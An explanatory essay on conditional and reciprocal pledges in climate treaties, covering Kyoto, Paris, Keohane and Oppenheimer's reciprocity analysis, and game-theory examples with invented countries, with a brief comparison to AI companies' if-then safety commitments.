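# Conditional and reciprocal pledges in climate and AI agreements

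## What a conditional pledge is and how pledge-and-review works

A conditional pledge is a promise that takes effect only if a stated condition is met. A country or company offers to do more than it would alone, provided that others pay or act too. In trade negotiations, governments have long offered to open their markets if others do the same, and the practice has spread to climate policy. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) counted more than 120 countries whose climate commitments explicitly depend on outside money or on stronger policies elsewhere. In 2026, AI companies and governments made similar conditional offers about slowing AI development.

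Most climate pledges today are made under a system called pledge-and-review. Each party sets and publishes its own pledge and submits to periodic review, but no authority enforces the pledge. Governments adopted this system only after a stricter one failed, because of who pays for emissions cuts and who benefits from them.

### Why each country gains by leaving the work to others

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the whole planet, wherever it comes from. When a country pays to avoid that tonne, it provides what economists call a public good, because it cannot exclude countries that paid nothing from the benefit, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. In *Paris*, Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016) call climate change a public bad. They point out that, except for a few very large emitters, a country's own emissions make almost no difference to the damage it will suffer. A country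 that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but receives only a small share of the benefit, so each country is tempted to free-ride, that is, to benefit from others' efforts without contributing.

The standard game-theory model for situations like this is the prisoner's dilemma. Police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept silent. Governments face a similar problem with emissions. Each saves money by not cutting, whatever the others do, but all end up with a worse climate than if they had cut together. One government's cuts don't change this, because its neighbour still saves money by doing nothing. The basic attraction of a conditional pledge is that it makes one government's effort depend on another's, which might help because a government that free-rides would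 then get smaller cuts from others.

The story fits only roughly. Falkner (2016), in *The Paris Agreement and the new logic of international climate politics*, adds that the costs of cutting emissions come early and the benefits late, which is unattractive to any government facing an election, and that some countries near the Arctic may even gain farmland from warming. More fundamentally, Aklin and colleagues note that some researchers doubt free-riding between countries is the main obstacle and point instead to the balance of political power inside each country. If those researchers are right, a foreign government's offer to do more would have much less influence.

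### From Kyoto to Paris

Governments first tried to escape the dilemma by negotiating binding targets. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992 set the general aim, and the Kyoto Protocol, adopted under it in 1997, set binding targets for 37 developed states and economies in transition, and for the European Union. Together they had to bring emissions to an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no targets. The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, reviewed this history in an advisory opinion of July 2025.

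Taken together, the countries with targets under the Kyoto Protocol complied on paper. But the United States refused to ratify, and Canada missed its target and withdrew. Russia and other post-Soviet states met their targets without trying, because their industry had shrunk after the fall of communism. Emissions from China and India grew fast. Falkner blames the protocol's design. Binding targets turn every negotiation into a dispute over how to share the burden, and governments that had struggled to meet their first targets were unwilling to accept a second round.

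In 2009, countries met in Copenhagen to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. After two weeks of fruitless talks, a small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, wrote a compromise, the Copenhagen Accord, under which countries would make voluntary pledges. Some of the pledges from this period were conditional. The European Union, for example, offered to raise its planned emissions cut from 20 to 30 per cent if others acted too. Many delegations objected to the Accord's content and to the way a few leaders had drawn it up. Because the UNFCCC works by consensus, a handful of states, none of them a major emitter, could block its adoption.

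Six years later, countries adopted nearly the same idea to general applause. In *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (2019), Milkoreit attributes much of the change to US politics. A treaty with new legal obligations for the United States would have needed the Senate's consent, which was unlikely. President Obama therefore wanted an agreement without binding emission targets, and spent the years after Copenhagen building support for one, above all with China. Milkoreit also credits other factors, including better management of the talks and the shock of Copenhagen.

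Voluntary pledges also made it easy to join. Keohane and Oppenheimer report that by mid-December 2015, 187 countries with about 95 per cent of global emissions had submitted plans, and staying out would have been embarrassing. The trade-off was that governments left the hardest question, who should cut how much, unanswered. The UNFCCC secretariat estimated at the time that the first pledges would lead to 2.7°C of warming even if every country kept its word.

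### What a country owes under the Paris Agreement

Under Article 4 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, each party must prepare, communicate and maintain a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a climate plan that the country writes for itself. A new NDC is due every five years and has to reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", in the light of its circumstances. Pledges may start low, but each has to go beyond the previous one, a rule known as the ratchet.

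In the review half of pledge-and-review, countries report their emissions and progress, and technical experts examine the reports. Every five years, beginning in 2023, all the parties hold a global stocktake of how far their combined efforts fall short, and each country is to take the result into account in its next NDC. There is also a compliance committee, but Article 15 makes it "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so the pressure on countries has to come from publicity.

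Keohane and Oppenheimer wrote in 2016 that countries had no binding obligation to carry out their plans, since the treaty only requires them to pursue measures "with the aim of" achieving them. The International Court of Justice has since read the same words more strictly. It considers submitting an NDC an obligation of result, so a country that fails to submit one is in breach. It considers carrying out the NDC an obligation of conduct, so a country need not guarantee that it will hit its target but must make its best efforts. The Court called the standard for those efforts stringent. A country is therefore in breach if it announces a target and then does nothing, but not if it tries hard and misses.

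The Court also rejected some states' argument that a country may put whatever it likes in its NDC. Taken together, NDCs must be capable of meeting the treaty's temperature goal. The implication for conditional pledges is an inference and not part of the ruling. If a country must already promise the most it can do, a rich government would need to justify withholding a cut it can afford until others act. A poor government that cannot afford the cut without help would have a much stronger case for making its pledge conditional.

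The opinion does not bind states, as Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere (2025) explain in *ICJ*, though a competent court could draw on the same law to order a government to replace an inadequate NDC. A country can also leave the Paris Agreement on one year's notice. The United States did so with effect from 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' formal notice, *United States of America* (2025), and is due to leave the UNFCCC in February 2027.

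So far, countries have not strengthened their pledges fast enough. The UN Environment Programme's assessment of October 2026, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints, covers new NDCs from about two thirds of all countries. Full implementation would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. The most demanding path that the programme still considers possible, which overshoots 1.5°C and returns to it by 2100, requires a 45 per cent cut. Even if countries carried out the conditional parts of their NDCs in full, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above that path, compared with total emissions of 58 billion tonnes in 2025.

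### The five pieces of a conditional pledge

Suppose that an invented country, Arvenia, publishes this:

> Arvenia will cut its emissions by 20 per cent by 2035. It will cut them by 30 per cent if, by the end of 2030, countries that produce at least half of the world's emissions have written cuts of 30 per cent into law. A UN expert panel will decide whether they have. If they have not, Arvenia's target stays at 20 per cent.

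The unconditional part is the 20 per cent, which Arvenia owes regardless of what others do. In some pledges this part is zero, so the party making the pledge owes nothing unless the condition is met.

The extra part, the further 10 percentage points, is worth something only if Arvenia would not have made those cuts anyway. A government that expects to reach 30 per cent through cheap solar power gives up nothing by offering the last 10 points "conditionally", and it may get something in return if others believe the offer.

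The trigger is the event that counts as meeting the condition. In Arvenia's pledge, countries with a certain share of emissions must have certain laws by a certain date. If Arvenia had instead asked for "comparable efforts by other major economies", honest readers could have argued for years about whether the condition had been met. The date matters too, because a trigger that could not occur until 2034 would leave only one year for the extra cuts.

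The Paris Agreement itself had an unusually clear condition for taking effect. Under Article 21, it would enter into force thirty days after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55 per cent of global emissions, had joined. The article also specifies which emission figures to use. A government that joined early accepted obligations that would begin only if enough others joined too.

Someone also has to decide whether the trigger has been met, and in Arvenia's pledge a UN panel does this. Without the panel, Arvenia would judge its own condition, and it would save money by finding that the others had fallen short. The Paris trigger avoids this problem because countries send their ratifications to the UN Secretary-General, and anyone can count them.

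The last part of the pledge is the fallback, which is what Arvenia will do if the condition fails. Arvenia states explicitly that its target will stay at 20 per cent. If it had promised only "30 per cent if others act", nobody could tell whether its target would otherwise be 20 per cent, 5 per cent or nothing.

No common rule requires governments to set out their conditions this neatly. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that the parties to the UN climate talks in Antalya in November 2026 could not agree on guidance about the features of NDCs and postponed the matter to their next session.

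### Conditions about money and conditions about action

Arvenia's pledge is action-conditional because its trigger is what other parties do about the same problem. If Arvenia offered the extra 10 points in return for $4 billion in grants, the pledge would be finance-conditional, with a trigger of outside money, technology or help with capacity. A country can combine the two. A finance condition may simply mean that the country cannot pay for more by itself. Donors can also give this support to one country and refuse it to another, which is not true of a stable climate. An action condition usually comes from a country that could afford the extra cut but is holding it back as a bargaining chip or out of fear for its industries.

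Article 4 of the UNFCCC text promises support to developing countries and recognises that more support "will allow for higher ambition", but it has no comparable sentence saying that more cuts by one country will allow for more by another. Aklin and colleagues see an unwritten condition of this second kind in the five-year cycle, since each government can look at what the others have pledged and done before it decides how far to go next.

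An action condition can be written as a matching clause, which commits its maker to do more if others do more, or as an escape clause, which lets its maker do less if others do less. Arvenia wrote a matching clause that would raise its pledge from 20 to 30 per cent if the other countries passed their laws. It could instead have pledged 30 per cent and kept the right to drop to 20 if they didn't. The two versions have the same result when it is clear whether the condition has been met. If that is unclear, or if the judge never reports, Arvenia stays at 20 per cent under the matching clause and at 30 under the escape clause. An escape clause also fits poorly with the ratchet, because the Paris text provides for changing an NDC midway only "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition".

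Matching and escape clauses differ from the "if-then" commitments that AI companies have adopted. In an if-then commitment, a company names a dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and promises certain safeguards once its own model has that ability. The company can test its model for the ability, and it owes the safeguards even if no rival adopts any. Some companies' safety policies also have clauses that depend on what competitors do, and those belong with matching and escape clauses.

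### Drawing out effort or excusing inaction

Aklin and colleagues give reasons why a conditional pledge might draw effort out of others and reasons why it might excuse inaction. A public offer can show voters and interest groups abroad that a better bargain is available than either side would accept alone. It may also be more believable because it would be awkward to abandon at home. But the same offer can suggest that its maker is not very committed, or that domestic support for action is weak. With so little enforcement, a foreign government also has no strong reason to trust the offer's promises of future action.

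Arvenia's pledge can be read either way. If the country would otherwise have stopped at 20 per cent, the condition adds a possible 10 points. If it would have reached 25 per cent anyway, the condition makes 5 points of ordinary policy depend on what others do. Arvenia can then stop at 20 if others do not meet the condition, and still have kept its word. Outsiders have to estimate what Arvenia would have done without the condition, because the pledge does not include that information.

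## Keohane and Oppenheimer on reciprocity in the Paris Agreement

A conditional pledge can influence other governments only if they expect the government making it to respond to what they do. Political scientists call this kind of response reciprocity. Robert Keohane, a political scientist, and Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist, examined its role in the Paris Agreement a few months after governments adopted the treaty. They concluded that reciprocity could help governments reach a climate deal but would be a poor way to make them keep it. They expected domestic politics to decide whether the agreement worked.

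### Why a treaty without an enforcer needs reciprocity

No world government can force a state to keep a treaty. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, as it did on Iraq in the 1990s, but it rarely does. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, and Keohane and Oppenheimer take their definition from earlier work by Grundig, Hovi, Underdal and Aakre, which sets three conditions:

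1. No member can benefit by withdrawing.
2. No member can benefit by failing to comply.
3. Both of these hold without outside enforcement.

Some agreements easily become self-enforcing. Once everyone drives on the right, nobody gains by driving on the left, and many industrial standards work the same way. Climate agreements are harder because governments are tempted to free-ride. Keohane and Oppenheimer argue that such agreements usually need reciprocity to be self-enforcing, which means that a government that fails to do its part has to expect its partners to respond in ways that hurt it.

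The cost of cooperation also matters, because when it is high, a government that pays while its partners do not can end up badly behind them. Keohane and Oppenheimer cite an estimate by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that a path likely to avoid two degrees of warming would reduce global consumption by 3 to 11 per cent by 2100. Costs were much lower under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because industry quickly found cheap substitutes and monitoring cost little. Governments could also threaten trade sanctions against the few states likely to stay out or cheat.

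### Making a deal and keeping it

Keohane and Oppenheimer distinguish two uses of reciprocity. In negotiation reciprocity, which is common in climate talks, each side promises concessions in return for the other's while they are making a deal. Enforcement reciprocity comes later, when members withdraw cooperation from a state that has broken its promise.

Trade agreements typically rely on enforcement reciprocity. A state that violates World Trade Organization (WTO) rules can lose benefits of membership. In aviation, a state that ignores safety rules may lose landing rights abroad, or foreign airlines may refuse to fly there. In both cases the penalty falls on the offender, and people in the punishing country have their own reasons to support it. Exporters want to deter foreign protectionism, and airlines want to avoid dangerous airspace.

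Neither advantage applies to climate agreements. Suppose a neighbour of Arvenia, the invented country with the 20 and 30 per cent targets, breaks its pledge and Arvenia cancels its own cuts. The extra warming affects the neighbour, but also Arvenia and every country that kept its pledge. Arvenia could restrict the neighbour's trade instead, but then Arvenian importers or exporters would lose business, and the dispute might spread to other issues. Keohane and Oppenheimer do not rule out such sanctions, but they expect governments to find them difficult.

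Some parties cannot credibly threaten to cancel their cuts. Keohane and Oppenheimer write that the European Union had little leverage in recent negotiations because it had already committed to very large reductions. Its domestic politics also prevented it from credibly threatening to do less if others failed to deliver. A promise to do more, such as the EU's earlier offer to raise its cut from 20 to 30 per cent, avoids part of this problem because the EU could withhold the extra cut without abandoning any existing policy. But if European voters want the larger cut anyway, other governments can expect to get it without meeting the condition.

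Keohane had drawn a different distinction thirty years earlier in *Reciprocity in international relations*, published in the journal *International Organization* (1986). Specific reciprocity is an exchange of things of equal value between named partners. In diffuse reciprocity, the parties define equal value less strictly and may treat their partners as a group, so a general sense of obligation matters more. In a footnote, Keohane traces the idea to the sociologist Peter Blau, who contrasted economic exchange, which has precise terms and requires no trust, with looser social exchange. In another footnote, he writes that diffuse cooperation depends on the group continuing to function rather than on how any particular member behaves.

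Arvenia's offer is close to specific reciprocity because it names percentages and a date. The Paris Agreement's five-year cycle is closer to diffuse reciprocity. Keohane thought each form had strengths and weaknesses. Governments using specific reciprocity can see a shortfall and respond to it, but they have to agree on what counts as equal, which is very hard for countries with different incomes and histories of emissions. Diffuse reciprocity avoids that disagreement but makes it easier for one member to do less than its share.

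### What Paris gained and lost by being vague

Keohane and Oppenheimer argue that giving governments discretion and keeping obligations vague let negotiators in Paris get around the obstacles that had stopped Kyoto. The resulting plans varied widely. The American plan was specific, and some observers thought it highly ambitious. China's was specific but perhaps not very demanding, and Russia's was neither specific nor demanding. Because governments could fit their plans to domestic interests, they were less likely to meet the kind of opposition that had kept the United States out of Kyoto. Vagueness appealed to governments that did not want firm commitments or were unsure they could meet their targets.

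Keohane and Oppenheimer say the "with the aim of" wording in Article 4 of the Paris Agreement resembles language in the 1992 climate convention that they call entirely ineffective. They read Article 14 as providing for little more than the global stocktake.

Keohane and Oppenheimer's harshest comments are about Article 13, on transparency, which they write "elevates vagueness to an art form". Its opening paragraphs stress flexibility. Some of its paragraphs on reporting state that developed countries "shall" provide information and that developing countries "should". The article leaves the procedures to a later conference.

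Keohane and Oppenheimer considered this a serious weakness because pledge-and-review relies on publicity. They expected that without publicity, governments would break promises unobserved and issue misleading statements about their actions.

Light obligations gave members little reason to withdraw, which satisfied the first condition for a self-enforcing agreement. Governments still faced the harder tasks of writing real transparency rules, meeting their targets and then raising them. Keohane and Oppenheimer warned that the reputational incentives that had led countries to join would not be enough for this.

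### Three groups and the bargains between them

To work out how governments might handle those decisions, Keohane and Oppenheimer sort the governments into three groups. For each pair of groups, they look for a "zone of agreement", a set of deals that would leave both groups better off than acting alone. They admit that the groups are simplifications. India and Russia, for example, were more reluctant to act than Brazil and China.

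The rich countries, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), want the large emerging economies to stop increasing their emissions within ten or fifteen years and start reducing them soon afterwards. They can offer money, technical help and cuts in their own emissions. Their governments must also persuade voters to pay for this, and must find ways to bind successors who may not share their views.

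The large emerging economies, which the article calls the BRICs (Brazil, Russia, India and China), put economic growth first. They want rich countries to cut emissions and know that those cuts depend partly on their own pledges. They therefore try to do enough to prompt others to act and to avoid sanctions, but not so much that their growth slows. Their bargaining power comes from the size of their present and future emissions. In exchange for limiting these emissions, they want emissions cuts and aid from rich countries, and access to markets for goods such as solar panels.

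Small, poor states have an interest in free-riding, provided nobody punishes them for it. They emit so little that others expect only a symbolic contribution. They also want money to adapt to a warmer climate. They have few ways to pressure powerful states, but they can appeal to fairness and deny a deal legitimacy. Rich countries also needed their consent in Paris because the agreement had to be adopted by consensus.

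Keohane and Oppenheimer think a deal between rich and poor states is fairly easy to reach. The rich states offer adaptation money and light reporting duties, and the poor states accept the agreement in return. Little was at stake between the BRICs and the poor states in 2016. The bargain that matters most for the climate is between the rich countries and the BRICs. They see room for a deal there too, because some emissions are relatively cheap to cut in emerging economies and rich countries can more easily supply the money and technology.

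A deal that suits both sides may still do little for the climate. Keohane and Oppenheimer imagine a high and a low equilibrium, in each of which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In the high equilibrium, the BRICs make substantial cuts, the rich countries pay a good deal towards them, and the poor countries do not organise against the agreement. This would require technical progress to make clean energy cheaper. In the low equilibrium, the rich countries and the BRICs carry on much as before while the agreement protects their reputations. Rich countries only pretend to pay for the climate action that poor countries and some of the BRICs pretend to take, and the poor countries are in effect exempt.

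Conditional pledges could fit easily into the low equilibrium. A government can promise a large cut it has no plans to make, in return for money it does not expect to receive. A donor can welcome the promise without sending the money, and each can then blame the other when the cut is not made.

Keohane and Oppenheimer don't quantify what each group would gain or lose, so their two equilibria are informed sketches rather than mathematical results. They also don't estimate how likely each equilibrium is. They argue that the outcome will depend less on the treaty's wording than on politics within and between the rich countries and the BRICs.

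### Why domestic politics decides the outcome

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) introduced the idea of a two-level game, in which a government must bargain at home and abroad at the same time. At the national level, groups press the government for policies they like, and politicians build coalitions among them. At the international level, governments try to satisfy those groups while limiting the harm from events abroad.

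Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn economic summit. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, the United States promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth. The governments kept nearly all of these promises. Putnam found that in each country a powerful minority inside the government had already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but had been losing the argument. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt posed as reluctant and, as Putnam puts it, "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured. Putnam judged that neither the foreign pressure nor the domestic minority would have been enough alone to get these policies adopted.

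Keohane and Oppenheimer hoped that domestic groups could use the Paris Agreement to shame their governments, as local campaigners can with human rights treaties, even though nobody enforces those treaties and states often violate them. They acknowledge a weakness in the comparison, which is that human rights treaties cost their sponsors little, whereas deep emissions cuts mean higher energy prices and taxes. They therefore think climate movements will matter most when they persuade their own supporters to accept these costs, and less when they only criticise other countries.

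Keohane and Oppenheimer also note that strong enough domestic pressure makes foreign inducements unnecessary. On that view, a conditional pledge from abroad has the most influence where the domestic contest is close, as it was in Bonn. The pledge changes little where a government is already determined to act or where opponents are firmly in control.

Some voters may not care much about reciprocity. Hovi and Skodvin (2016), in *Climate Governance and the Paris Agreement*, summarise a survey experiment by Bernauer and colleagues, who found strong public support in China for unilateral climate policy. Survey respondents do not have to pay for the policy, so this is weak evidence about how they would react to higher bills. The finding does fit the view that domestic factors matter more than international bargains.

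### The case that shared punishment cannot work

Houskeeper (2024) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Three Essays on the International Politics of Climate Change* that climate treaties so far have relied on a form of reciprocity too weak to make them work. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, a working paper that matches one of those essays, sets out the argument in full. Under the weaker form, "collective reciprocity", the only penalty for cheating is that the whole effort may fail. Under "club reciprocity", members shut a cheat out of a benefit such as market access, while everyone else keeps it.

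Fear of collective failure will lead a country to make an expensive cut only if that cut is likely to decide whether the effort succeeds. This can happen in a small group, but in a large one each member can expect the effort to succeed or fail whatever it does. Keeping the treaty small doesn't help, because a few countries cannot stabilise the climate and so have little reason to comply. Under a treaty broad and demanding enough to succeed, each member is tempted to leave the work to the rest. On this account, negotiators moving from Kyoto to Paris kept adjusting how many countries took part and how much they promised, when neither was the underlying problem.

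The paper also estimates what emissions would have been without each treaty, based on emissions in comparable countries. After controlling for income and democracy, it finds no measurable effect of Kyoto on emissions, or of Paris up to 2022. It does find an effect of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of strong greenhouse gases. It estimates that Kigali lowered annual HFC emissions in countries with stringent commitments by about 12 per cent of their 1990 level. Kigali restricts trade with states that stay out or cheat, and provides money to those that comply.

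The Paris result is less conclusive than it looks. Nearly every country made some pledge, so the paper compares countries with stringent pledges to countries with weak ones. If Paris led both groups to do more, the comparison would not show it. The analysis also leaves out China and India, because both received a great deal of foreign money for emissions projects. The margin of error is wide enough to include a cut of about 8 per cent of 1990 emissions in the countries with stringent pledges.

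The contrast with Kigali may also arise because HFCs are easier to give up than coal and oil. Keohane and Oppenheimer credit the success of the original Montreal Protocol to cheap substitutes as well as the threat of trade sanctions. The Kigali result supports the case for penalties aimed at the offender, but it cannot show that such penalties would work for carbon dioxide, which costs much more to cut. The working paper proposes carbon tariffs and climate finance tied to compliance, but concedes that finance will probably stay limited.

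### The case for building trust gradually

On a more hopeful reading, each round of Paris pledges is a step in a longer relationship. Governments begin with promises that carry little risk, watch who keeps them, and can risk more in the next round if their partners deliver. Norway's lead negotiator, Aslak Brun, describes the Paris provisions this way in the journal issue that Hovi and Skodvin edited, saying they create conditions in which voluntary cooperation can develop without a strong UN authority.

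On this reading, a government can respond to others' failure to do their part by withholding its next increase in ambition. It does not have to abandon a policy already in place, which Keohane and Oppenheimer thought the EU could not credibly threaten to do. Withholding an increase is easier, so the threat is more credible, although the harm from the smaller emissions cut still falls on everyone.

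Trade is a partial precedent because, as Keohane and Oppenheimer recall, governments built the WTO on decades of earlier, looser agreements. But those agreements already rested on reciprocity, and one country could withdraw benefits from another. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* makes a related objection, that diffuse reciprocity often grows out of successful specific reciprocity. In climate policy, governments turned to diffuse reciprocity after specific reciprocity had failed.

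Both readings can be partly right. Governments might raise their pledges in response to one another, which researchers have tried to test statistically, and still not carry them out. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a laboratory game in which the economist Scott Barrett and a colleague saw something like this. When players reviewed each other's pledges, they set a higher common goal and promised more, but most contributed less than they had promised, and the total was barely higher than without the review. The players had no voters or courts to answer to, so the game leaves out the domestic pressure that Keohane and Oppenheimer placed their hopes in, but it does show that rising pledges alone are poor evidence of growing trust.

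### Which claims later evidence can check

Keohane and Oppenheimer's prediction about transparency is the easiest to check, and it is now partly out of date. A later conference adopted the detailed rules that Article 13 had left open, and UNFCCC's *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement* gives 31 December 2024 as the deadline for the first reports under them. According to *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement*, 86 parties met the deadline, fewer than half. UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) records that more than 100 had reported by mid-April 2025, and that those countries produced about 75 per cent of global emissions in 2020. Governments have therefore made the system more transparent than the agreement's text gave Keohane and Oppenheimer reason to expect. The number of reports does not show whether transparency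 makes governments cut emissions more.

Keohane and Oppenheimer were right about lighter duties for poor states. The least developed countries and small island states may submit much of the required information at their discretion, according to the UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*. Keohane and Oppenheimer also mentioned the HFC talks then under way as one of several opportunities for governments to cooperate outside the Paris process. Those talks produced the Kigali Amendment later that year.

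To tell the high equilibrium from the low one, researchers would need to know how much rich countries have paid and whether emerging economies have cut emissions by more than they would have anyway. Payments can be counted, though donors and recipients dispute what belongs in the total. Estimates of what emissions would have been without the agreement are uncertain, as the attempt to measure the effect of Paris shows.

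The claim about domestic politics is the hardest to test because it can be used to explain almost any result afterwards. Whether or not a country cuts its emissions, the outcome can be attributed to the strength or weakness of its climate movement. A fairer test would follow Putnam's method in Bonn. Researchers would look for a government in which supporters of a climate policy were losing the argument, then use records from the time to find out whether a promise made abroad helped them win.

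## When "I will if you will" changes what countries do

A hypothetical example shows when a government gains by meeting the condition in another government's pledge. Arvenia and four neighbours can each cut their emissions by up to 10 units. Cutting one unit costs a country 1 and gives each of the five countries, including itself, a benefit of 0.4.

The five benefits add up to 2, so each unit is worth twice its cost to the group. But a country that cuts a unit alone pays 1, gets back 0.4 and loses 0.6. If all five cut a unit, each pays 1, gets back 2 and gains 1.0. Arvenia's result depends on how many of its neighbours cut:

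| Neighbours that cut one unit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvenia cuts one unit | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Arvenia cuts nothing | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

In every column, Arvenia is better off by 0.6 if it cuts nothing, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with five players. To change Arvenia's choice, its neighbours have to make their own cuts depend on whether Arvenia cuts. If they all cut when Arvenia does and all stop when it doesn't, Arvenia gets 1.0 by cutting and 0 by not cutting.

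### Binding everyone to the lowest number

One way to link each country's cuts to the others' is a common commitment. Each of five countries proposes a cut of 0 to 10 units, and a referee makes all five cut by the lowest number proposed.

Suppose the lowest number among Arvenia's neighbours is 6. If Arvenia writes 3, everyone cuts 3 units and Arvenia gains 3. If it writes 6 or 10, everyone cuts 6 units and it gains 6, because the lowest number is then 6. Whatever the neighbours write, 10 is never worse for Arvenia than a smaller number, and it is better whenever the smaller number would have been below all of theirs. Game theorists call this a weakly dominant choice. Arvenia takes no risk by writing 10 because it never has to cut more than its neighbours do.

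The rule does not quite guarantee success. If two neighbours write 0, nothing Arvenia writes makes a difference, so all five countries writing 0 is also an equilibrium, or stable outcome. But a country would have to be careless or very pessimistic to write 0, since writing 10 could only help it.

*Price carbon — I will if you will* (MacKay, Cramton and colleagues, 2015), published in *Nature* shortly before the Paris conference, proposed reciprocal commitments as an alternative to pledge-and-review. In its example game, ten players have $10 each, and a referee doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally. Players get back only 20 cents of each dollar they put in, so a selfish player gives nothing. If everyone has to contribute the amount of the lowest pledge, a player who pledges nothing keeps $10, and one who pledges $10 ends up with between $10 and $20.

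Real countries struggle to find a single number that represents a comparable commitment for all of them. According to MacKay and colleagues, the Kyoto negotiators considered at least ten formulas for sharing out emissions cuts and could not agree on any. The same percentage cut from 1990 levels is easy for a country whose economy has shrunk since then and hard for one whose economy has grown. MacKay and colleagues proposed a minimum carbon price instead. Each government could reach it through taxes or tradable permits, and would keep the revenue.

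In their practical proposal, unlike in the game, countries would set the price by a super-majority vote. This would leave a coalition of countries willing to pay that price, so one reluctant country could not hold it at zero. They also considered enforcement necessary, but compared individual pledges to speed limits that drivers choose for themselves, which police could enforce perfectly without slowing anybody down.

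### A laboratory test

In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested the idea on 500 people in Munich, who played for real money in groups of four. In most groups the players had different incomes and got different benefits from the common project, from 0.4 to 0.8 per unit invested. Players could stay out of the negotiations, and those who joined followed one of three sets of rules. Under the rules modelled on Paris, each player committed to an amount they chose themselves. Under the rules modelled on the early Kyoto talks, the players had to agree unanimously on a package with a separate amount for each person. Under the common commitment, the lowest proposal applied to everyone who had joined.

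The table gives average investment as a percentage of the amount that would have been best for the group.

| | Own pledges | Tailored package | Common commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different players, enforced | 45 | 48 | 83 |
| Different players, not enforced | 34 | 34 | 52 |
| Identical players, enforced | 41 | 58 | 57 |

The tailored package did badly mostly because only 43 per cent of negotiations over it ended in agreement. When the players were identical, an equal split was the obvious package, and the common commitment no longer had an advantage. A common commitment therefore seems to help partly by giving different parties a single number to agree on, as well as by protecting against free-riding.

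Standard theory predicts no investment without enforcement, because players can promise anything and then keep their money. Many kept their promises anyway. Enforcement still helped, and it helped most under the common commitment, where it added 31 percentage points, compared with 11 and 14 under the other two sets of rules.

A successful agreement also gives countries a reason to stay out of it. If Arvenia's four neighbours have bound themselves to cut, Arvenia gets 1.6 per unit outside and 1.0 inside. Schmidt and Ockenfels expected this to reduce participation, but 82 per cent of players joined the enforced common commitment, almost the same share as when players made their own pledges. A government might find it easier to stay out than a student in a laboratory game. The experiment also favoured cooperation, because every player stood to gain if all four invested.

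### One reluctant country

Now suppose one of the five countries, Brenland, gets a benefit of only 0.15 from each unit that any country cuts. If all five cut one unit each, Brenland pays 1 and gets back 0.75, so it loses 0.25. It will therefore write 0, and the lowest-number rule will hold the other four at zero as well. Each of those four misses out on a gain of 1.0 per unit.

Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge this problem. They write that among 192 countries some will always be unwilling, and that an agreement based on the lowest common denominator would make no progress. They favour starting with a club of large economies and using border taxes and financial support to bring in others later.

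Brenland's neighbours could also pay it to change its mind. Any payment above 0.25 per unit turns Brenland's loss into a gain. If the neighbours pay 0.30 between them, each gives up 0.075 and still gains 0.925, while Brenland gains 0.05 and prefers the highest number on the list. The payment has to depend on the cut, because Brenland would keep a lump sum and still write 0. This is the strategic argument for conditional finance, and it applies even if Brenland is rich, because its neighbours would lose more from a refusal than from the payment. MacKay and colleagues suggested making all payments from a climate fund proportional to the agreed carbon price, which would give poor countries a reason to vote for a higher one.

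The payment Brenland needs depends on what its neighbours would do if it refused. A payment of 0.25 is enough only if its refusal would stop all the cuts. If the other four would cut anyway, Brenland gets 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 for doing nothing. To come out more than 0.6 ahead by joining, it would need a payment of more than 0.85. The neighbours could afford this, because Brenland's unit is worth 1.6 to them in total, but they would pay over three times as much for the same cut.

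Brenland also has a reason to understate its benefit. A country that gets 0.4 from each unit could claim to get 0.15 and collect the payment, and its neighbours may have no good way to check.

### The empty threat

With Brenland's benefit restored to 0.4, all five countries are alike again. The other four now announce that each will cut a unit only if Brenland does. If Brenland believes them, it cuts, because it would gain 1.0 by cutting and nothing otherwise.

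Suppose Brenland refuses anyway. The four can carry out their threat and get nothing, or they can go ahead without Brenland. If they go ahead, each pays 1 and gets back 1.6, a gain of 0.6. They are therefore better off going ahead, as long as they can hold one another to the deal. Brenland then gets 1.6 without cutting anything, so if it can foresee this, it has no reason to give in. Keohane and Oppenheimer thought the European Union was in much the same position as the four, because it could not credibly threaten to do less.

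The same reasoning applies to the next country. If a second one drops out, the remaining three each gain 0.2 by continuing, so they continue. If a third drops out, the last two would each lose 0.2 by continuing, so they stop. Each member knows that its leaving would end the cuts only when the group has three members. The example therefore points to a stable agreement among three of the five countries, while the other two free-ride and each get 1.2 per unit.

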